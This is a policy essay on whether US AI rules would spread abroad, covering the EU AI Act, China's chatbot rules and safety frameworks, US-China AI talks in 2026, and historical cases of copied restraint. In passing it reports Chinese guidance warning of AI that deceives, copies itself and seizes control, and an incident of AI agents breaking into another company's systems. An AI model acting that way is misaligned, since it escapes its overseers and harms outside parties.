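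The EU's AI Act has had few imitators. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reports that Peru has passed two laws that echo the Act but may lack the means to enforce them, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. CEPA's count may be a little low, because South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems. Even so, *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) finds that the EU's influence is less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. Network Law Review also gives reasons to expect limited EU influence, but says a definite answer will need more evidence.

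The EU has since delayed part of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amendment in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Other governments can still copy the text, but they must wait longer to see whether it works. The delay also suggests the EU had doubts about the cost or the timetable.

Other governments have even less to copy from the United States. It has no comprehensive federal AI law, its state laws are new, and the White House Accord is a page of voluntary promises. The AI Act's poor record abroad suggests that passing a law first, in a large market, is not enough to get other governments to adopt it, though it doesn't show that they would ignore a strong US statute.

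### How China wrote its rules

China has often borrowed from foreign law. Siegmann and Anderljung note that its rules on chemicals, toy safety, mergers and genetically modified food all drew on EU models. Its 2021 privacy law gives people GDPR-like protections against companies, but not against the state. A former vice-minister of commerce said China had used European experience in writing its anti-monopoly law. For these reasons, Siegmann and Anderljung thought China more likely than the United States to borrow from the EU's AI Act, provided the borrowed rules didn't restrict government surveillance.

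But China regulated several kinds of AI before the EU or the US Congress did. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in an app, took effect in March 2022. They require companies to explain roughly how these algorithms work and let users switch them off. Draft rules on deepfakes from January 2022 said people should know when AI had generated what they were looking at.

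Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that China may have borrowed from a 2018 California law requiring some bots to identify themselves, but they found no evidence that it did. They warn that similar laws don't prove copying, because two governments may choose the same solution to the same problem. To establish copying, we would need to know which law came first and how officials in one country learned from the other.

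The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online speech, published draft rules on chatbots in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese lawyers and companies criticised the draft as too strict. In July the agency and six others issued a softer version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. The draft had made developers responsible for the accuracy of their training data, while the final rules required them to take steps to improve it. The agencies also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, and exempted models that a developer doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

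That exemption makes sense if the main worry is what chatbots say to the public. The Measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical standard from February 2024 explains how to do the assessment and lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with political content, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of a separate set it should answer, so a company can't pass by training its chatbot to avoid every sensitive subject.

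None of this looks like a copy of US law. There was no comparable federal statute to borrow, and the political content requirements come from China's existing censorship. The Measures may still have borrowed smaller elements, such as their privacy provisions, from Europe by way of China's own privacy law. Their rules on approval before launch are much stricter than any in the United States, but the Measures require very little of a lab that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in-house.

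### Weapons and loss of control

The 2024 standard also has a passage that would fit easily into a US lab's safety framework. It tells developers to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that can deceive people or copy itself. It also mentions models that might help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But none of these dangers is among the 31 listed risks that the required tests cover.

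The standard came from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. In September 2024 TC260 published a broader document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. It says AI could make it easier for non-experts to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also says future AI might gather resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A second version, published a year later, gave more attention to these extreme risks. Both versions are guidance, with no penalties for companies that ignore them.

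In February 2025, China also revised its national emergency plan to list AI risks alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. In Paris that month, Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The association is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has no power to make companies do anything.

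The timing of the TC260 documents suggests some foreign influence. In November 2023 China joined the United States, the EU and more than 20 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Around the same time Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, co-wrote a paper on extreme risks from AI with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The TC260 documents then described many of the same dangers.

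But Chinese officials had been writing about control for longer than that. In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, a committee under China's science ministry published ethical norms stating that AI must always remain under human control. The idea may still have come from abroad, since an EU expert group had made human oversight one of its principles in 2019. But the Communist Party probably doesn't need foreign influence to see a powerful system nobody controls as a threat.

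Chinese scientists probably took much of their list of AI dangers from an international discussion in which American and British researchers were prominent. Chinese leaders may have accepted the list because it fitted concerns they already had. If so, the influence came through research and summits, and did not depend on any US law. This influence also hasn't led to binding duties. Chinese companies have made voluntary commitments, but Beijing hasn't required them to test, before training or releasing a model, whether it could help with weapons or lead to loss of control.

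China could do this faster than the US. Its Cyberspace Administration can already keep a chatbot off the market, and TC260 could add biological weapons to the list of required tests. But the existing law wouldn't cover a model that a lab only used internally, so regulators would need to extend it to AI development as well as public use.

### China's own standards abroad

China also competes with the United States in exporting rules. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China would struggle to spread its rules through foreign companies, because they often make separate products for the Chinese market. They thought the rules were more likely to spread through Chinese exports and to governments that share the Communist Party's aims. A government that wants to control chatbots' answers about it would find China's Measures a more useful model than California's SB 53.

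Rules can also spread through technical standards. A Chinese standards institute with close ties to the government has been active in the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Siegmann and Anderljung say that Europe has usually had the most influence in ISO, partly because US companies and associations don't coordinate their standards work as closely. China has put much more effort into international standards bodies since 2012. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and the camera maker Dahua, were proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Developing countries that lack the resources to write their own standards often adopt the agency's.

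China has also tried to create new institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai. The organisation might only help poorer countries use AI, or it might also promote Chinese rules to them.

US rules could spread less conspicuously through standards bodies. If ISO accepted an American method for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, Chinese companies could use it as an international standard without appearing to follow US law. But ISO standards are voluntary unless a government or customer requires them. They also take years to write, and an AI test can be out of date in months.

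### The US–China dialogue

Bengio told senators in 2023 that the United States needed to agree with China on safety measures. The two governments held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month Xi Jinping visited the White House for a two-day summit. It ended without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for a line to report incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

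The two governments then published separate accounts of their agreement, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The US called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither account mentions a rule for companies in either country.

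On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese regulators already assess chatbots before launch, so if they found an American test for biological risk useful, they could require it without a new kind of law. Chinese officials would then be adopting an American practice by their own choice, regardless of what Chinese labs had copied.

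Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI, under which humans should always take part in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech report adds that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons. The new agreement is broader, if both sides understand it the same way. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check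 compliance.

The incident channel was also unfinished. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the meeting that the two sides still had to settle the details. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that Trump and Xi expect to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which will give them another chance to do so. After three summits in 2026, the two countries had agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents, but they had not agreed on any requirements for either country's labs.

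### Would US rules strengthen a US negotiator?

A US official who asks China to make its labs test for dangerous capabilities will probably hear that US federal law doesn't require this of American labs. The companies' voluntary accord is a weak answer, because they could stop following it without breaking the law. The president's position is also unclear. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he also said he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A statute would give Beijing better evidence of what Washington was prepared to do, and it would be harder for the next president to drop.

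The incident channel is a more practical reason for domestic rules, because a government can only warn others about accidents it knows about. China and California both require companies to report serious incidents, but no federal AI law requires American labs to report them to the federal government. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the White House might not find out until the lab, California or the victim told it.

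The main argument against the United States regulating first is that China would then not have to offer anything in return for US labs slowing down. Bessent thinks the US gets its bargaining power from its technical lead, and a rule that delayed American labs by months might reduce that lead. The argument is somewhat persuasive for limits on training, where each side would like the other to go first. It is much weaker for tests and incident reports, which take little time and help the United States even if China does nothing. Congress could also write a limit that took effect only when China adopted one, though each side would then need a way to check that the other was complying.

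A US law could also give Chinese labs a reason to comply with US rules without a treaty. The EU did this with privacy by making data transfers easier for countries with comparable protection. The United States could allow Chinese AI services into its market only if they passed the same tests as American ones. As with liability, this would influence only labs that wanted American customers, and Americans could still download the other labs' weights. The United States would have to make its own labs take the tests first, or Beijing could fairly call the requirement protectionism.

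## Did followers copy the leader's restraint in earlier technologies?

Four cases from the 1960s to the 1980s show whether other countries copied a technology from the United States, its rules for using it, or its restraint in using it. The cases are a Soviet copy of an IBM computer, safety rules for genetic engineering, the end of the US biological weapons programme, and the ban on ozone-destroying gases in spray cans.

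### The Soviet copy of IBM's System/360

In 1966 the Soviet economic plan called for a family of compatible computers, with speeds from about 10,000 to a million operations a second. IBM had just started delivering such a family, the System/360, which let customers move to a bigger machine without rewriting their programs. Soviet factories were each making computers of their own design, with little software for any of them.

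The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* is a memoir by V. K. Levin, who led the system's preliminary design in 1967. He says nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to write the operating systems and other basic software the new computers would need. In January 1967 a commission recommended copying the structure of a foreign computer exactly, so that foreign programs would run on the copies. IBM's design was the best documented, and Soviet bookshops sold translated manuals. The British company ICL and the German company Siemens offered licences for similar machines at lower prices, but the Soviet government didn't provide the foreign currency in time. At the end of 1969 the government chose IBM's design.

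People who were there disagree about how much the choice between IBM and ICL mattered. Drawing partly on what the computer designer Bashir Rameev told him, Boris Malinovsky describes a bitter conflict in 1969 between supporters of the two in his 1994 history of Soviet computing. Levin replies that the conflict was personal and changed little, because the two designs were so similar. He was defending a decision he had worked for, but if the designs were as similar as he says, choosing ICL would also have tied Soviet computing to an American model. Some prominent Soviet scientists had wanted to develop a Soviet design instead.

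The new computers were called Ryad, meaning "row" or "series". The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concludes that public and proprietary technical information about IBM's computers helped the designers more than studying actual machines did. Some copies were closer to IBM's machines than others. An East German model combined features that no single IBM model had and ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on one of the Soviet models. Another CIA paper, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, estimates that the project was at least three years behind schedule.

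Once the Soviet bloc had adopted IBM's design, its later computers had to stay compatible with it. When IBM released the System/370, the Ryad designers set out to add the same features, including virtual memory, which lets a program use more memory than the computer physically has. In 1980 the CIA expected Soviet designs to grow more like IBM's while falling further behind. It estimated that the Soviet bloc had been about seven years behind in the mid-1970s, and predicted that in the late 1980s it would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

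IBM's design choices steered Soviet computing for about two decades, even though US export controls kept IBM out of the Soviet market. The Ryad designers also tried to reproduce some of IBM's safeguards, including the file protection in System/370. The case supports the claim that followers build what US labs build, but it doesn't show whether they would copy restraint, because IBM wasn't holding anything back for safety.

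### Safety rules for recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result into bacteria. Some worried that the new microbes might infect laboratory workers or the public. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second inserted DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer.

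The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, almost a third of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the affected American research, then had a committee write detailed guidelines. Many biologists wrote to complain about the first full draft, mostly because they thought it was too lax. The committee had the draft revised, and in December it compared three versions line by line and voted on each item.

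The guidelines came out in June 1976 as conditions on research funding, not as a law. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment (laboratory equipment and procedures that keep microbes in) and a level of biological containment (weakened microbes that would be unlikely to survive outside the lab).

*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how Europe took up the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research. In February 1976, a committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading biologists, proposed using the forthcoming guidelines throughout Western Europe, except in Britain, which was setting up its own scheme. Hans Zachau, a German member, argued that European countries couldn't arrive at rules very different from the American ones. Several smaller countries were waiting for EMBO's advice.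 France and West Germany drafted national guidelines, which the committee also reviewed.

European scientists had practical reasons to go along. They would be the first exposed if an experiment went wrong, and they had little evidence about the risks on which to base different rules. They also worried about competition. Charles Weissmann, a biologist in Zurich, recalled someone telling him in effect that the Americans had collected the first interesting results and were now asking everybody else to stop. If both sides followed the same rules, neither would gain an advantage from looser ones.

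The Europeans also helped to write the rules they adopted. Two members of EMBO's committee attended the American drafting meetings, and Weissmann told the NIH that EMBO would consider any further tightening unjustified. The science journalist Nicholas Wade described EMBO's influence at the time as a kind of "veto power". Cassata and de Chadarevian argue that most earlier histories neglected the Europeans' role. EMBO's committee regarded the NIH guidelines as the strictest rules anyone needed, and started experiments on mice that it hoped would justify looser ones. This makes the case weaker evidence for copying, since the followers accepted limits they had helped to keep mild.

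The strict period was short. The NIH relaxed its safety conditions in 1979, according to the Belgian Biosafety Server's *Biosafety worldwide*. A high-containment laboratory that European governments had paid for in Heidelberg was soon obsolete. European biologists copied the Americans' restraint, but this meant a few months' delay and a few years of extra precautions. We don't know what they would have done if the Americans had asked for a ten-year pause.

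### Biological weapons

By the late 1960s both the United States and the Soviet Union had advanced biological weapons programmes (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its stockpile and do only defensive research. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". US officials also thought biological weapons had little military use, and the country still had nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive notes that neither Nixon nor his adviser Henry Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, which may mean they didn't think they had given up much.

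Many governments soon promised to do the same. Countries began signing the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Britain had proposed a treaty four months before Nixon's announcement, so these governments were not simply following him. The British draft banned research on biological weapons and provided for on-site inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, so the treaty gave its members no way to check on each other.

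The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but did not copy the American restraint. It secretly expanded its own programme, a decision that Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates to between 1969 and 1971. Soviet scientists were to make microbes more useful as weapons through genetic engineering, including the recombinant DNA methods that Western biologists were writing safety rules for. The programme became the largest of its kind in history, and it drew on the abandoned American one. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that a Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design declassified in the 1970s.

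Soviet archives on the subject are closed, so historians have worked out the motives mainly from interviews with scientists who weren't senior enough to witness the decisions. Zilinskas thinks a large part was played by Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body. Ovchinnikov knew that Soviet biology was far behind and apparently saw weapons as the way to get money for it. He is supposed to have said that the leadership wouldn't pay for ten new medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine.

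Nixon's decision may have had some influence in Moscow, though not enough to end the Soviet biological weapons programme. Some officials in the Soviet defence ministry already thought biological weapons were ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with so many nuclear ones. Zilinskas suggests that the American decision might have strengthened their case. But General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, probably countered that the Americans had lied and moved their work to universities and private companies.

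It isn't clear how many Soviet officials believed that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Scientists who joined the Soviet programme were told so at compulsory KGB briefings, which some found crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former US weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the US programme had ended, but may not have told the people making decisions. The New York Review of Books quotes Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet programme, as saying that he and his colleagues were "the victims of our own gullibility". He too came to believe that the most senior officials had known the US programme was over.

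US intelligence may have made the suspicion worse by feeding the Soviet Union false hints that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was working for the Americans. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether US intelligence had been a little too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake", but say only that it may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. According to an Arab News opinion column, *Hypocrisy about biological weapons*, the CIA also kept a small store of biological agents and toxins after Nixon's order, including 100 grams of dried anthrax. This was tiny beside the Soviet programme, but it meant that US compliance was less complete than Nixon had promised.

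Western governments didn't get detailed evidence of the Soviet programme until a leading scientist defected to Britain in 1989. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes documents showing that Soviet leaders were still debating how to cover it up in the last years of the Cold War. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, but later Russian officials have denied that it was ever offensive.

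### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans. Manufacturers could switch to pumps or to cheaper gases such as propane and butane, and many American shoppers had already stopped buying cans that used CFCs.

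Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans. The European Community did much less. In 1980 it asked for a 30 per cent cut in CFC use in spray cans and capped its members' capacity to produce CFCs. Its factories weren't running at full capacity, so production could still grow. The US ban also didn't cover CFCs used in refrigerators, in foam or to clean electronic parts. These uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its earlier peak.

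When governments tried to negotiate a treaty, each side proposed what it had already done. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans, and the European Community wanted a ceiling on production capacity. They couldn't agree, and the convention they signed in Vienna in March 1985 contained no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring.

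In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that didn't join, and later to restrict imports from them of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would therefore lose export markets. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries had set up a fund to help with the cost.

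Explanations for the treaty's success vary. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, emphasised diplomacy and American leadership while the science was still uncertain. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade measures mattered most, because they made joining more attractive than staying out. Others credit the chemical companies. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. It preferred one rule for everybody to a US law that would not bind its European competitors.

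These explanations are compatible, and the substitutes were partly a result of regulation. DuPont cut back its research on them around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it when new rules looked likely. The 1978 ban alone led only a few countries to follow, all rich and already worried about the environment. The others agreed to substantial cuts only after the ozone hole was discovered over Antarctica, when substitutes were on the way and countries that stayed out faced trade penalties.

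### Four conditions

Followers might be more willing to copy restraint if they would lose little by it, can check that others are keeping to it, and have a substitute for what they give up, and if cheating would bring no military advantage. The table compares the cases on these conditions. It leaves them blank for the System/360 because there was no restraint to copy.

| | System/360 | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons | CFCs |
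|---|---|---|---|---|
| What followers copied | Technique | Technique, rules and a short pause | Soviet Union: technique, and the rule on paper only | A few countries: the spray-can ban. Most: a later treaty |
| Was restraint cheap? | – | Yes, for most laboratories | For the United States, yes | Yes for spray cans, less so for other uses |
| Could others verify it? | – | Partly, through funders and published work | No | Mostly, because there were few producers |
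| Was there a substitute? | – | Yes, weakened microbes and safer laboratories | Nuclear weapons, for both superpowers | Yes for spray cans, later for other uses |
| Did cheating bring a military gain? | – | Not in ordinary research | Soviet planners thought so | No |

Having a substitute for biological weapons was clearly not enough to stop a country from building them, since the Soviet Union had as good a substitute as the United States did and built them anyway. The Soviet Union thought the weapons would be militarily useful, and nobody could check whether it was complying with the treaty, so we can't tell from this case which of the two mattered more. Inspections might have stopped the programme, or the Soviet Union might have refused to sign a treaty that required them.

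The second and third cases both involve recombinant DNA methods. Biologists in open laboratories accepted American safety rules within a couple of years, while the Soviet military paid other biologists to use the same methods on plague and anthrax. Whether followers copied American restraint seems to have depended less on the technology than on who was using it and why.

### How AI differs

Soviet computing couldn't easily move away from the System/360 because programs written for it wouldn't run on a different design. AI models respond to ordinary language, so customers can switch between them fairly easily, and a lab can change how its models work without making its customers start again. Chinese labs can therefore probably depart from American design choices more easily, although the chips and software they train on may constrain them more. The Soviet bloc was also years behind, which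 made IBM's design look like a safe choice. A Chinese lab that is only months behind has more reason to try its own ideas.

Recombinant DNA research depended on public grants, and the researchers wanted to publish. AI labs are mostly private companies that keep their best methods secret and lose revenue when they delay a product. Biologists could also relax their rules as their fears faded, but the accidents of 2026 have made people more afraid of AI, so any restraint may have to last much longer than it did in the 1970s.

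Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his own officials thought were nearly useless. Officials in Washington and Beijing don't see advanced AI that way. But most of the US rules under discussion would require labs to give up much less than Nixon did. For example, a lab that has to test its model for hacking skills still gets to keep the model.

Limits on biological weapons and on AI would both be hard to verify. A vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory, and a data centre looks the same whatever model it is training, though large data centres are difficult to hide. Soviet officials could dismiss Nixon's decision because they had no good way to confirm it, and some had reasons not to want to. Chinese officials could dismiss US AI rules just as easily if the tests and results stayed secret. Independent auditors and published results would make that harder, but the Soviet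 minister's visit suggests that access alone may not persuade people who expect to be deceived.

CFCs came from a few chemical plants, and customs officers could stop a cylinder of gas or a refrigerator at the border, but they can't stop somebody from downloading a model. Manufacturers also found other gases that did the same job, whereas nobody has a substitute that can do everything a frontier model does without the dangers. A narrower rule, such as one requiring readable reasoning, might be more like the spray-can ban if it barely reduced performance. The CFC rules changed what companies made more than how fast they worked, so they are better evidence about the direction of AI development than about its pace.

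We can't estimate from these four cases how often followers copy restraint. They are well-known episodes, chosen because their outcomes differed, and a list that included pauses in nuclear testing or limits on human cloning might look more or less encouraging. The four conditions seem to explain these cases, but they were also drawn from them, so we would need other cases to test them.
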